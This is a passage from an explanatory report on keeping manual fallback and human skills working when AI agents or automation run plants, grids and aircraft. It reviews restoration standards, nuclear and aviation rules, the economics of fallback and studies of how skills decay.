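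Two agents from different suppliers can still depend on the same services. They may rent servers from the same cloud company, use the same internet connection or draw power from the same substation. Shared training data is harder to spot. If both agents learned from a pump manual that gives the wrong normal position for a valve, they could make the same mistake while each seemed to be working perfectly. Spain's wind and solar plants are a physical example of a shared weakness. Many companies owned them, but one rule about reactive power made them all respond to falling output in the same unhelpful way.

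Supporters of this view reply that engineers can build redundant systems from different components. Airbus has long fitted its airliners with flight-control computers that use different processors and run software written by different teams. The utility could run its backup on site, on separate hardware with its own power and sensors. The backup also has to use those separate parts. Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors to measure the angle between its nose and the oncoming air, but the software behind the crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, relied on only one at a time.

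Developing systems separately does less to prevent shared failures than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students working independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, different versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would predict, partly because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Most versions were very reliable, so having several could still be useful. But a utility could not safely multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance of them all failing at once, and the same caution seems sensible for AI agents that different companies trained on similar material.

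Conventional software has advantages over a second AI agent as a fallback. A controller with a few fixed rules shares no model or training data with the agent it replaces, and engineers can test it much more thoroughly. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, point to technical guidance on putting safety functions that use no AI around AI-controlled equipment. They would allow full automation for tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds. But they want human approval before a system restores service, and people in command during a crisis, because AI may behave unpredictably in situations unlike those it was trained on. They base their case on regulations, standards and earlier research, and did not test it on a working plant.

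Fixed rules fail in unfamiliar situations too. The scheme that cut off customers in Spain followed its rules, but its designers had not planned for that emergency. A utility with no operators would need a backup that could either handle such an emergency or hold the plant in a safe state until help arrived. The second kind is much easier to build, but it depends on somebody outside still knowing how to fix the plant.

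Backup machines also need test runs. Richmond's automatic power switch failed when it was needed, and some of the generators meant to restart the Iberian grid failed to start, as heise reports. The hypothetical utility would have to regularly take its main agent offline and let the backup run the real plant, with someone present who could take over if it failed. The cost of the backup should include that person's wages.

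## The view that rules and practice can keep manual fallback working

Testing a backup costs money every year but in most years brings customers no visible benefit, so it is easy to postpone. People who hold the third view accept Bainbridge's point that automation ends everyday practice and that someone has to provide a substitute. They argue that fallbacks decay mainly where nobody has a duty to maintain them. Some industries have that duty by law, and their staff regularly rehearse tasks they may never have to perform.

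The hypothetical water utility's duties would be much lighter. In the United States, a 2018 law would require it to write an emergency response plan and review it every five years, but it wouldn't have to show that its six operators could carry out the plan.

### Restarting the grid in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the continent's power grids, and regulators make them binding. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005-3) covers restarting a grid after a blackout. In the United States, it replaced an earlier version under *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018), an order from the federal energy regulator, FERC. The standard has been mandatory in British Columbia since October 2020.

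Each company that operates a transmission grid must write a restoration plan and have it approved by its reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wider region. The plan lists every black-start unit and its cranking path, the lines and transformers through which the unit sends power to start other power stations. It sets out the first switching steps and the acceptable limits for voltage and frequency. It must cover the restart until operators can choose which customers to reconnect next without having to base that choice on keeping voltage or frequency within limits.

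| Duty | How often | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Review the plan and submit it to the coordinator | Every year | Dated review sheet, revision history or receipt |
| Submit a revised plan after an unplanned permanent change to the grid that affects it | Within 90 days | Dated review sheet, revision history or receipt |
| Verify that the plan would work, using real events, simulations or tests | Every five years | Documents such as power-flow calculations |
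| Test each black-start unit | At least once every three calendar years | Record of the date, duration and time taken to start |
| Train control-room operators in restoration | Every year | Copy of the training material |
| Train the staff who start black-start units, and field crews with unusual restoration tasks | Two hours every two calendar years | Training material, with dates and durations |

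The owner of a black-start unit must also tell the grid operator within 24 hours if a change to the unit affects its role in the plan. These duties should keep a restoration plan from falling ten years behind the equipment, as Richmond's procedures had.

The duties do less to maintain people's skills. Two hours of training in two years is about 0.05% of a full-time employee's working hours. Control-room operators must train every year, but NERC sets no minimum number of hours in this standard. A copy of the course material also doesn't show whether anyone learned from it. Separate NERC rules, however, require these operators to hold a certificate of competence.

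A test of a black-start unit can also omit a lot. The unit must start without help from the grid and then energise a busbar, the metal conductor that connects circuits in a substation. If it can't energise the busbar during the test, the tester can instead check that the relay for closing the circuit breaker would work. Companies may use simulation to verify the rest of the cranking path, the route that carries power to the next station. A unit could therefore pass its tests for decades without ever starting another power station.

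### Great Britain's deadline

NERC's EOP-005-3 sets no deadline for restoring power, but Great Britain has one. In 2021 the government issued its standard to the company that now runs the country's grid, the National Energy System Operator (NESO). According to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*, the company must have arrangements in place by 31 December 2026 to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

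The deadline is less than three months away and still stands, but some of the supporting rules will be late. NESO's *GC0186* (2026), a consultation that ran in September, proposes requiring network companies to reconnect customers quickly enough and introducing restoration plans for whole regions. The final proposals are due to go to the energy regulator, Ofgem, in late spring 2027. NESO says it would be ideal, but not critical, to have them in force by the end of 2026.

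NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, reports that reconnecting a block of customers every ten minutes would improve modelled restoration times by about a third. All the companies that run local networks have indicated that they can do this. The country could therefore meet the standard before the rule on switching speed takes effect, but for now that depends on the companies' assurances.

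Nobody can test a national restoration in full without blacking out the country, so the main evidence that it would work comes from a computer model. NESO assumes that the first customers get power back two and a half hours after it declares an emergency, that 12 local restoration plans can start at once, and that each generating set has a 2% chance of failing. It rates the risk that such assumptions stop matching reality at four out of five for both likelihood and impact. The 2% figure in particular needs checking against how real units perform, because some have failed their tests.

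The rest of the evidence comes from power station owners and is mostly self-reported. In their 2025 returns, owners of 60 of the 72 gigawatts covered (83%) confirmed that, by the deadline, their stations would be able to withstand 72 hours without outside power. Owners of 56 gigawatts (78%) said they would have completed every required check, including testing telephones and reviewing restoration procedures. NESO considers this enough to meet the targets and plans to introduce selective on-site checks in the coming years.

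Tests of contracted black-start providers are stronger evidence. Of the 13 assessments completed when the draft came out, the most thorough included energising lines, transformers and busbars, restoring supplies and synchronising a second generator. That goes well beyond the North American minimum.

Staffing is a bigger worry. NESO gives a likelihood of three out of five to the risk that high turnover and heavier workloads will leave the industry with too few people by the deadline. One of its remedies is for former control-room staff to keep their authorisation, which should be a fairly cheap way to hold a reserve if they also keep practising. Training rules depend on someone experienced being left to teach, so some organisations also run programmes to retain what their experts know.

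Automation is entering restoration work too. NESO has ordered software that will recommend restoration routes to its engineers. NESO rated late delivery as quite likely but gave it the lowest possible impact score, presumably because the engineers can still plan a restoration by hand. If new engineers learn the job with the software, losing it could matter much more in ten years.

### Reactor controls and pilots' hands

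US nuclear rules cover equipment as well as people. Since 1993, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) policy on digital safety systems has called for "diverse" manual controls, which differ in design from the computers and work independently of them, to guard against common-mode failure. An operator in the main control room can use these controls to start a whole safety function, such as emergency cooling, without opening each valve separately. The policy also calls for independent displays that show whether the function is working.

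Applicants prove that they meet the policy mainly through engineering analysis, which the NRC reviews. If they rely on operators as the backup, they must show that the operators would have enough time to act. For some faster failures, a 1984 rule requires automatic backups instead. In pressurised-water reactors, for instance, separate equipment must start the backup supply of cooling water and stop the turbine if the normal shutdown system fails. Since 2023, the NRC has allowed applicants to make more use of risk analysis to justify other designs.

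*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* summarises what US regulators require of reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. All licensed operators also take an operating test each year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. The practice and the test matter because an operator could spend every required shift watching a plant that runs normally.

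The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The autopilot can still do nearly all of the flying between takeoff and landing. In 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights, but it set no minimum for ordinary flights. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, government auditors found in 2016 that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

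Since 2019, the FAA has required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and flying without reliable airspeed readings. For everyday flights, it still relies largely on guidance. An inspector can count a reactor operator's shifts from records, but an airline can follow the FAA's advice on manual flying without anyone knowing how much its pilots do.

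### Advice on AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners published guidance on operators' skills and on running a plant without its AI. They recommend teaching staff how to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration readings, voltages or their own senses, and what to do when the output is wrong. They also say that involving people in decisions helps maintain the training those people would need in an emergency.

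The agencies recommend a failsafe that returns each AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They want operators to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before the plant switches, and want emergency procedures to include ways to bypass or replace the AI. They also advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to its vendor, and to make sure they can turn off its AI features themselves.

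The guidance is voluntary. The agencies don't say how many people should be able to run the plant, how often they should practise or how anyone would prove it. A utility could also follow the advice on failsafes with conventional software alone, which would suit people who want machines to replace manual fallback. In these respects, the guidance is closer to the FAA's 2013 advice than to the rules for reactor operators. Existing binding rules still apply after a company adopts AI, though. A North American grid company that used AI agents would still have to train its operators in restoration every year.

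### When a fallback counts

Shelby offers a stricter test for AI in financial firms. He writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A firm with such a fallback should record that it has no fallback, even if its continuity plan describes one.

A firm following his proposal first lists every AI system that each important service depends on. It then rates each system by how critical it is and whether the firm could replace it or manage without it. Critical systems with no working fallback go in the top tier, which calls for the board's attention and a plan for leaving the supplier. Those with a fallback go in the second tier and stay there only if the firm rehearses the fallback.

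One of his invented cases is a firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the old rules and has no other way to do the job without AI, the model belongs in the top tier. The firm could reduce the risk by maintaining a version of the rules.

Shelby also wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate an AI system can become before they treat it as having failed. A model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, so a firm that measures only downtime might never switch to its fallback. A utility's agents could likewise keep the pumps running while their chlorine dosing gradually becomes less accurate.

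His framework is a proposal, and it doesn't specify how many staff or rehearsals are enough. But he argues that UK financial firms already have a legal duty to keep important services within their limits on disruption, and that regulators apply this duty to AI as to any other technology. If he is right, a bank whose fallback exists only on paper may already be breaking the rules. These rules don't cover water utilities, though a utility could use the same test.

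### Why firms underfund fallback

An example with invented figures shows why firms often need a rule. Suppose a manual fallback costs $2 million a year and always works, and each year there is a 1% chance of a failure that would require it. Without the fallback, such a failure would cost the firm $50 million and society $1 billion, including the firm's loss.

| | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if there is a failure and no fallback | $50 million | $1 billion |
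| Expected saving from the fallback, per year | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the fallback, per year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Net benefit, per year | −$1.5 million | +$8 million |

The fallback's value to society is five times its cost, but its value to the firm is only a quarter of its cost. The firm's managers could understand the risk perfectly and still cut the fallback. Doing so would save $20 million over ten years, with about a 90% chance of no failure in that time. Competitors that had made the same cut could charge less than a firm that hadn't.

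In this example, if the fallback worked less than a fifth of the time, the expected saving to society would fall below $2 million and the money would be better spent elsewhere. A regulator therefore needs evidence both that the firm has paid for the fallback and that it works.

A penalty can change the firm's decision. The firm gains an average of $1.5 million a year by dropping the fallback, so if inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it each year, the fine would have to exceed $3 million. Making the firm liable for the full $1 billion could also work, unless the firm would go bankrupt before paying it all.

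Regulators can also spread the cost. When the UK government consulted on the restoration standard, the affected parties supported it as long as it didn't put any of them at a commercial disadvantage. Generators can now claim back eligible costs of preparing for 72 hours without outside power. NESO also plans to work on exemptions with those facing prohibitive costs. Cost recovery and exemptions make the duty easier to accept, although each exemption weakens it.

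Correcting these incentives may not be enough. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation whose staff look for errors with help from an automated checker. The organisation bears all the harm from errors it misses. Replacing a weak checker with a very good one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But human skill then adds so little on ordinary days that the organisation stops providing routine practice. When the very good checker fails after a long period of working, staff detect only 21.5% of errors at first, compared with 75% when the weak one fails.

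Total costs are still lower with the better checker, so the organisation hasn't made a mistake by its own standards. It has minimised average harm, but that doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance in an emergency. In the model, requiring staff to always be able to detect half the errors unaided would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. It would add nothing for the organisation with the weak checker, which already meets the requirement.

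The paper also works out how much skill an organisation needs in reserve if new training takes time to have an effect:

starting skill = required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training starts to help. If 10% of the skill fades each month and new training helps only after four months, the organisation needs about 1.37 times the required skill level (1 ÷ 0.9³) when the outage starts. Retraining people once the automation fails won't help during those first four months.

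These figures come from a model with assumed rates of skill loss and learning, and they cover only spotting errors, which is one part of running a plant by hand. The water utility's reserve could also be smaller, because its operators would be practising throughout the outage. But the model shows that, under plausible assumptions, a fully accountable organisation can choose a weak fallback. The paper suggests adapting the reactor rules to people who check AI's work. They would do a minimum amount of checking unaided, take regular tests, and practise under supervision if they fell behind. An organisation could make the tests realistic by planting known errors in work it had already verified.

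### What a drill can find

Drills make a fallback look better than it is. Staff usually know the date, so managers can put the best crew on shift and check the fuel tank the day before. Most drills also cover only part of the job. A simulator won't reveal a flat battery in a substation, and starting one generator doesn't show whether three companies can coordinate a restart by telephone.

Tests could become narrower still. In its September consultation, NESO asked whether some black-start tests could stop at the circuit breaker instead of energising a dead section of busbar. Testing only to the breaker would be simpler, and the proposal's stated aim is to keep any new test as robust as the present one, but a failure in any step left out could go unnoticed.

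A successful announced drill is therefore fairly weak evidence that a fallback will work in a real emergency. A failed drill is much stronger evidence that it won't, since a crew that can't start a generator with a month's notice is unlikely to start it with none. Drills can be worth running for the faults they find, even if nobody relies on the passes.

Reviewers catch some faults on paper. A member of the group working on the British changes noticed that staff controlling power stations in several regions from one room might have to follow different procedures for each during a blackout. But a reviewer can't tell from a document whether a generator will start or an engineer will remember the next step. NESO reports that its recent exercises showed the value of practising the whole process with network owners and others involved, and it planned a joint exercise with the transmission companies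 for 2026. NESO gives no details of what went wrong, so its report is only modest evidence of how much the exercises revealed.

The hypothetical utility could run a more demanding drill by switching its agents off for one shift each quarter, with a day's notice and the agents ready to resume if the water quality slipped. It would find out whether the crew on duty could set chlorine doses by hand and whether the "hand" position on each pump switch worked. But six people can run the plant by hand for one shift far more easily than for a month of shifts, so the utility would also have to work out who would cover the other shifts and confirm that they could do the job.

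## How fast unused skills fade

A quarterly drill keeps a crew ready only if they retain most of what they practise for three months. The utility could drill far less often if skills lasted for years, but few employers would pay for enough practice if skills faded within weeks. Measurements suggest that retention depends heavily on how experienced the person is and on the kind of skill. People who have only recently learned a task lose much of it within months. Experts seem to keep the physical part of a job much longer than the mental part, which makes up most of the work of restarting a stopped plant.

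### Newly learned skills

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies that trained people in a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. They measured the loss as

d = (average score after the gap − average score just after training) ÷ SD

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1 means that the average person has dropped to a level that about five in six newly trained people would beat.

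| Time without practice | Number of results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.03 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.54 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.95 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.42 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.04 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.28 |

The figures jump around because each row combines different tasks and different people. People presumably don't get better again between the second week and the third month. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three, covering 275 people, come from gaps of over a year. (The paper's abstract gives −1.4 for that last group, which doesn't match its detailed results.) About 88% of the results come from laboratory studies. Overall, the results are good evidence that beginners lose a lot of skill quickly, but weak evidence about an operator who dosed chlorine by hand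 for fifteen years and then stopped.

The average d was −0.75 for physical tasks, which depend on strength and coordination, and −1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions. But Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, and such rehearsal helps most with cognitive tasks. An operator who thinks through a restart on quiet nights might therefore lose less skill than the average suggests.

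The loss was also much greater when the second test took place under different conditions from the first (−2.07, against −0.94 when conditions were similar). The larger figure is based on only four results, so its exact size means little. Still, it is a reason to worry about operators who learn manual control in a classroom and then need it at night when half the plant has lost power.

Estimates of the loss vary widely. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average of −0.38, compared with −0.97 for Arthur and colleagues. It also found no clear linear relationship between how long skills went unused and how much was lost.

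*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) uses far more data, 1,344 results from 457 reports, and gives the best available estimate of how fast skills fade. Without practice, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months. For example, an operator who improved from 40% to 90% of steps correct during training would drop to 65% after about 6.5 months.

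Losing half in six and a half months is about the same as losing 10% of what remains each month. At that rate, an annual drill would leave newly trained staff below the halfway point for about five and a half months of every year. The review covers only procedural skills that involve movement, such as opening a series of valves in the right order. If cognitive skills fade faster, as Arthur and colleagues found, these figures would underestimate how quickly staff lose the ability to diagnose faults.

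### What airline pilots keep

Earlier reviewers thought that how long a skill lasts depends most on how much people practice it after first getting it right. Arthur and colleagues couldn't test this properly, because only 30 of their 178 results included the necessary information. Airline pilots provide some further evidence, because they learn to fly by hand, often over many years, and then spend most of their working lives watching automation do it.

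At NASA's Ames Research Center, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. They averaged about 17,800 flying hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, switched off.

Their hand control was mostly sound. While approaching the airport area without either aid, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments. They missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven of 48, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. They did worse in the much busier climb after an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director, compared with two of 32 with it.

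The pilots had far more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position. The researchers took away the computer that follows the route and had them navigate by radio beacons. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the published minimum height, and only one completed the whole sequence without a significant error.

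The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the others, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off.

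Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Following the automation closely may preserve thinking skills, in which case an operator who questions her agents' decisions would keep more of her ability than one who skims their summaries. But the pilots whose minds wandered more may already have been worse navigators, and data from 16 pilots isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

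These pilots had trained and passed tests in flying by hand earlier in their careers, but the researchers had no scores from that time, so the experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. An older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested the same pilots before and after a gap. After four months without flying, their control of the aircraft held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. This makes skill loss a more likely explanation for the 747 pilots' mistakes, although those pilots had kept flying, in automated cockpits.

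### Where the pilot studies disagree

*Flying the Needles* (2016) seems to contradict the finding that hand control lasts. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand, without a flight director. Half worked on short-haul routes and half on long-haul routes, where crews make only a few flights a month and so rarely practice landing. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor of accuracy than total flying experience or time since flight school.

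The two results do not necessarily conflict. The NASA researchers counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, such as letting the course needle swing to the end of its scale. *Flying the Needles* measured how far pilots deviated from the correct path, which can reveal much smaller differences. The NASA experiment also had no short-haul group for comparison, because all its pilots flew the 747, mainly a long-haul aircraft. Long-haul pilots could easily be less precise than short-haul pilots and still stay within safe limits most of the time.

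*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) also found that recent hand-flying mattered more than a pilot's longer-term experience of it. Speed control was one of the abilities affected, which fits the 747 pilots' difficulty after an abandoned landing. So years of experience don't seem to protect permanently against losing precision, even if they protect against gross errors. A veteran water plant operator, for example, might still be able to keep the chlorine within legal limits by hand but let it swing more than she once did.

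For *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 pilots at US airlines fly five basic manoeuvres in a simulator, without a briefing and using only raw instrument readings. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the standard for an airline transport licence. The average grade was below that standard on all five, ranging from under 2.4 for a holding pattern, which pilots rarely if ever fly this way, to 3.2 for takeoff. Gillen reasonably assumes that these pilots once had the skills, but he had no earlier grades for comparison.

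Unlike *Flying the Needles*, Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of large aircraft, who may land only twice in 20 hours of flying, and pilots of smaller ones, who may land a dozen times. With 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, he could have missed a moderate difference. Routine landings may also give little practice at flying by raw instrument readings, because many pilots leave the flight director on when they fly by hand.

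About four in five of his pilots agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined, yet all 30 agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw readings alone. This confidence is his most useful finding for anyone planning a fallback, because a utility that asked its operators whether they could still run the plant by hand might get similarly hopeful answers.

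*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the FAA, compared eight current pilots with eight who had not flown at all for six to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eleven of the 16 who had stopped flying returned for another test about five months later.

Pilots seemed to forget most about how the automation worked, including how the flight computer interacts with the autopilot. They remembered more about basic flight control and standard flight profiles. Their ability to gather information, combine it and make estimates also seemed to decline more than their ability to plan or communicate. The researchers relied mainly on what pilots said aloud as they flew and had only eight people per group, so these findings are better treated as leads than as measurements.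 If they are right, manual fallback also requires practice with the automation's controls, because an operator who has forgotten how to disconnect an agent may be unable to switch to dosing by hand.

Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming the computer to fly a holding pattern, and those still flying regularly were no better at it than the rest, so time away from flying wasn't the whole explanation. Regular work maintains only the skills it uses. Some pilots' accounts of what they had done also didn't match the recordings, much like the misplaced confidence that Gillen found.

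### Doctors after three months with AI

Pilots mostly use conventional automation rather than AI. The best-known measurement of skill loss involving AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without it in the three months afterwards.

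Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. So the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous ones, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

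A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of the AI from other things that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra work could have lowered detection by tiring the doctors or leaving less time for each patient. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing.

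Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They reply that the two periods were close together, and that the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. After they adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They also concede that detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those centres' rates in the first three months had been high by chance. Chance could explain why those two centres fell furthest, but it would explain the overall fall only if the starting rate across all four centres had also been unusually high.

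The results from days with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had AI. In an earlier trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth, so if nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen to about 34%. The shortfall of nearly nine points is larger than the six-point drop on days without AI.

Overreliance could have made doctors less careful both on days with AI and on days without it. But a change in the patients or the workload would also lower both figures, and would explain why the gap between them (25.3% against 22.4%) looks fairly ordinary for this system. The study is therefore only modest evidence that AI caused the decline.

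The study by Budzyń and colleagues is even weaker evidence that skills fade through disuse, because the doctors had hardly stopped practising and did almost half of the later procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI left doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. Such a lapse of attention matters to patients as much as a lost skill, but it might disappear after a few weeks of working without AI, whereas forgotten knowledge would have to be learned again.

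### Never learning the skill at all

All of these studies start with people who could once do the job. Operators who join a plant after its agents are installed may never learn to do it, and estimates of how fast skills fade don't apply to them. Bainbridge worried about them in 1983, and experiments can now test part of her argument.

In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised experiment for the AI company Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers used a programming library that was new to them, half with an AI assistant and half without. In a quiz straight afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The biggest gap was on finding errors in code, the skill they would need most if the assistant made a mistake. The assistant group also finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference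 could have been due to chance.

Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate the harm. But the experiment covered one library and a test taken within minutes, so it doesn't show that the programmers would still be behind after a year on the job.

How people use the AI probably matters a lot. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score well, while those who handed over the whole task did badly. But they chose their own approach, and the keener ones may have asked more questions. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided that problem in a larger experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school students by assigning the type of AI at random. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

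Operators who have let a skill lapse need different training from those who never learned it. Suppose two of the hypothetical utility's six operators joined after the agents took over. In a single drill, they might do no worse than a veteran who hadn't touched the dosing pumps for eight years. But people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so after a week of manual work the veteran would probably be well ahead. Short refresher sessions would suit her, but the newcomers need proper training first, preferably while the veterans are still there to give it.

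### A study that could settle it

Existing research doesn't show how fast an experienced operator loses the ability to diagnose and restart a plant that AI normally runs. The laboratory studies mostly test novices after short gaps in practice, most of the studies of pilots have no earlier scores for the same people, and the Polish study has no comparison group of doctors who continued to work without AI.

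A better colonoscopy study would randomly choose which centres get the AI and test every doctor without it beforehand and at intervals afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one, it would need about 820 procedures in each group, or more because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. Budzyń and colleagues suggest randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works one period with AI and one without. These need fewer doctors, but any lasting loss of skill would carry over into the second period and distort the comparison, a problem that separate groups would avoid.

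Researchers could test experienced plant operators on a realistic simulator and then randomly assign them to manual practice monthly, quarterly, yearly or never. After two years, everyone would face an unannounced fault and a full restart. Researchers would have to measure retention on the first attempt because, as *Procedural skill retention and decay* notes, people start relearning as soon as they begin. They should then let the operators continue for several days to see how quickly they recover. A group of new recruits, some trained with AI and some without, would show how much of the problem comes from people never learning the skills.

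## Whether experts' knowledge can be kept after they retire

Practice can preserve a skill only while the person who has it still works at the plant. Once the hypothetical utility's veterans retire, their knowledge survives there only if they taught it to someone, wrote it down or put it into a machine. Nuclear operators have run programmes to preserve retiring workers' knowledge for more than twenty years. The programmes seem good at identifying who has rare knowledge, and they probably save a fair amount of it, but their published results don't show whether successors could do the job alone.

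### How many people are about to leave

In a 2025 survey by the Association of Energy Engineers, 24% of North American respondents said they intended to retire within five years and another 16.9% within ten, according to Utility Dive. Planned retirements had risen since the 2024 survey. These figures are only a rough guide to how many workers utilities will lose, because the survey covered energy professionals in general and people change their minds about retiring.

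The US Department of Energy counted 67,900 nuclear workers in 2024. It reported that 60% of them were aged 30 to 54, and that there were 23% fewer workers under 30 than in energy overall. World Nuclear News' *US nuclear workforce continues to grow, report finds* quotes the department's conclusion that "a significant chunk" of these workers will probably retire over the next decade. The 60% figure is poor evidence for this, because those workers will all still be under 65 in ten years. The shortage of workers under 30 is more worrying, because it leaves fewer people for retiring experts to teach.

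Expanding nuclear power would make the shortage worse. An official advisory board calculated in July 2025 that the US goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity in 25 years would require three times as many workers, according to Roll Call's *Worker shortage looms over new US nuclear power focus* (2025). The board listed high retirement rates and a lack of training facilities among the barriers. Existing plants would need their experienced workers to do their own jobs and train newcomers, while new plants tried to hire them away. In Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear workforce needs more people, prime contractors tell conference*, one contractor's executive claims that only two people enter the industry for every five who retire, but he gave no data and his company has jobs to fill.

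Many people also leave long before retirement. NRECA's *Survey*, an article from the association of electric cooperatives, reports that more than 7% of US energy workers left for reasons other than retirement in 2022, the highest rate in the 17-year history of an industry survey, while retirements had stabilised. In the survey's 2023 edition, 56% of energy workers had less than ten years' service, according to the American Public Power Association. Employers often know about a retirement years ahead but may get only a few weeks' notice of a resignation. Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026) reports that the federal office that cleans up US nuclear weapons sites went from 1,272 staff to 856 in two years. Those staff don't run plants, but a utility that lost a third of its people that fast would have little time to interview them.

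### Scoring who would be missed

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, started one of the best-known retention programmes in 2002. According to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006), about 35% of its nuclear staff had retired in six years, and another 35% would become eligible to retire within the next five. The International Atomic Energy Agency published TVA's method for other operators in 2006 and updated it in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017). The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) of Eskom, South Africa's national power company, uses the same factors.

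Managers first give every employee two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon the person will leave and one for how hard their knowledge would be to replace.

| Score | Expected departure | Knowledge the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years to train; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Third year | Critical, but with some documents or some duplication elsewhere; 2–4 years to train |
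| 3 | Fourth year | Important, but documented or shared with colleagues; 1–2 years to train |
| 2 | Fifth year | Covered by clear, current procedures; under a year to train |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common; outside recruits need little training |

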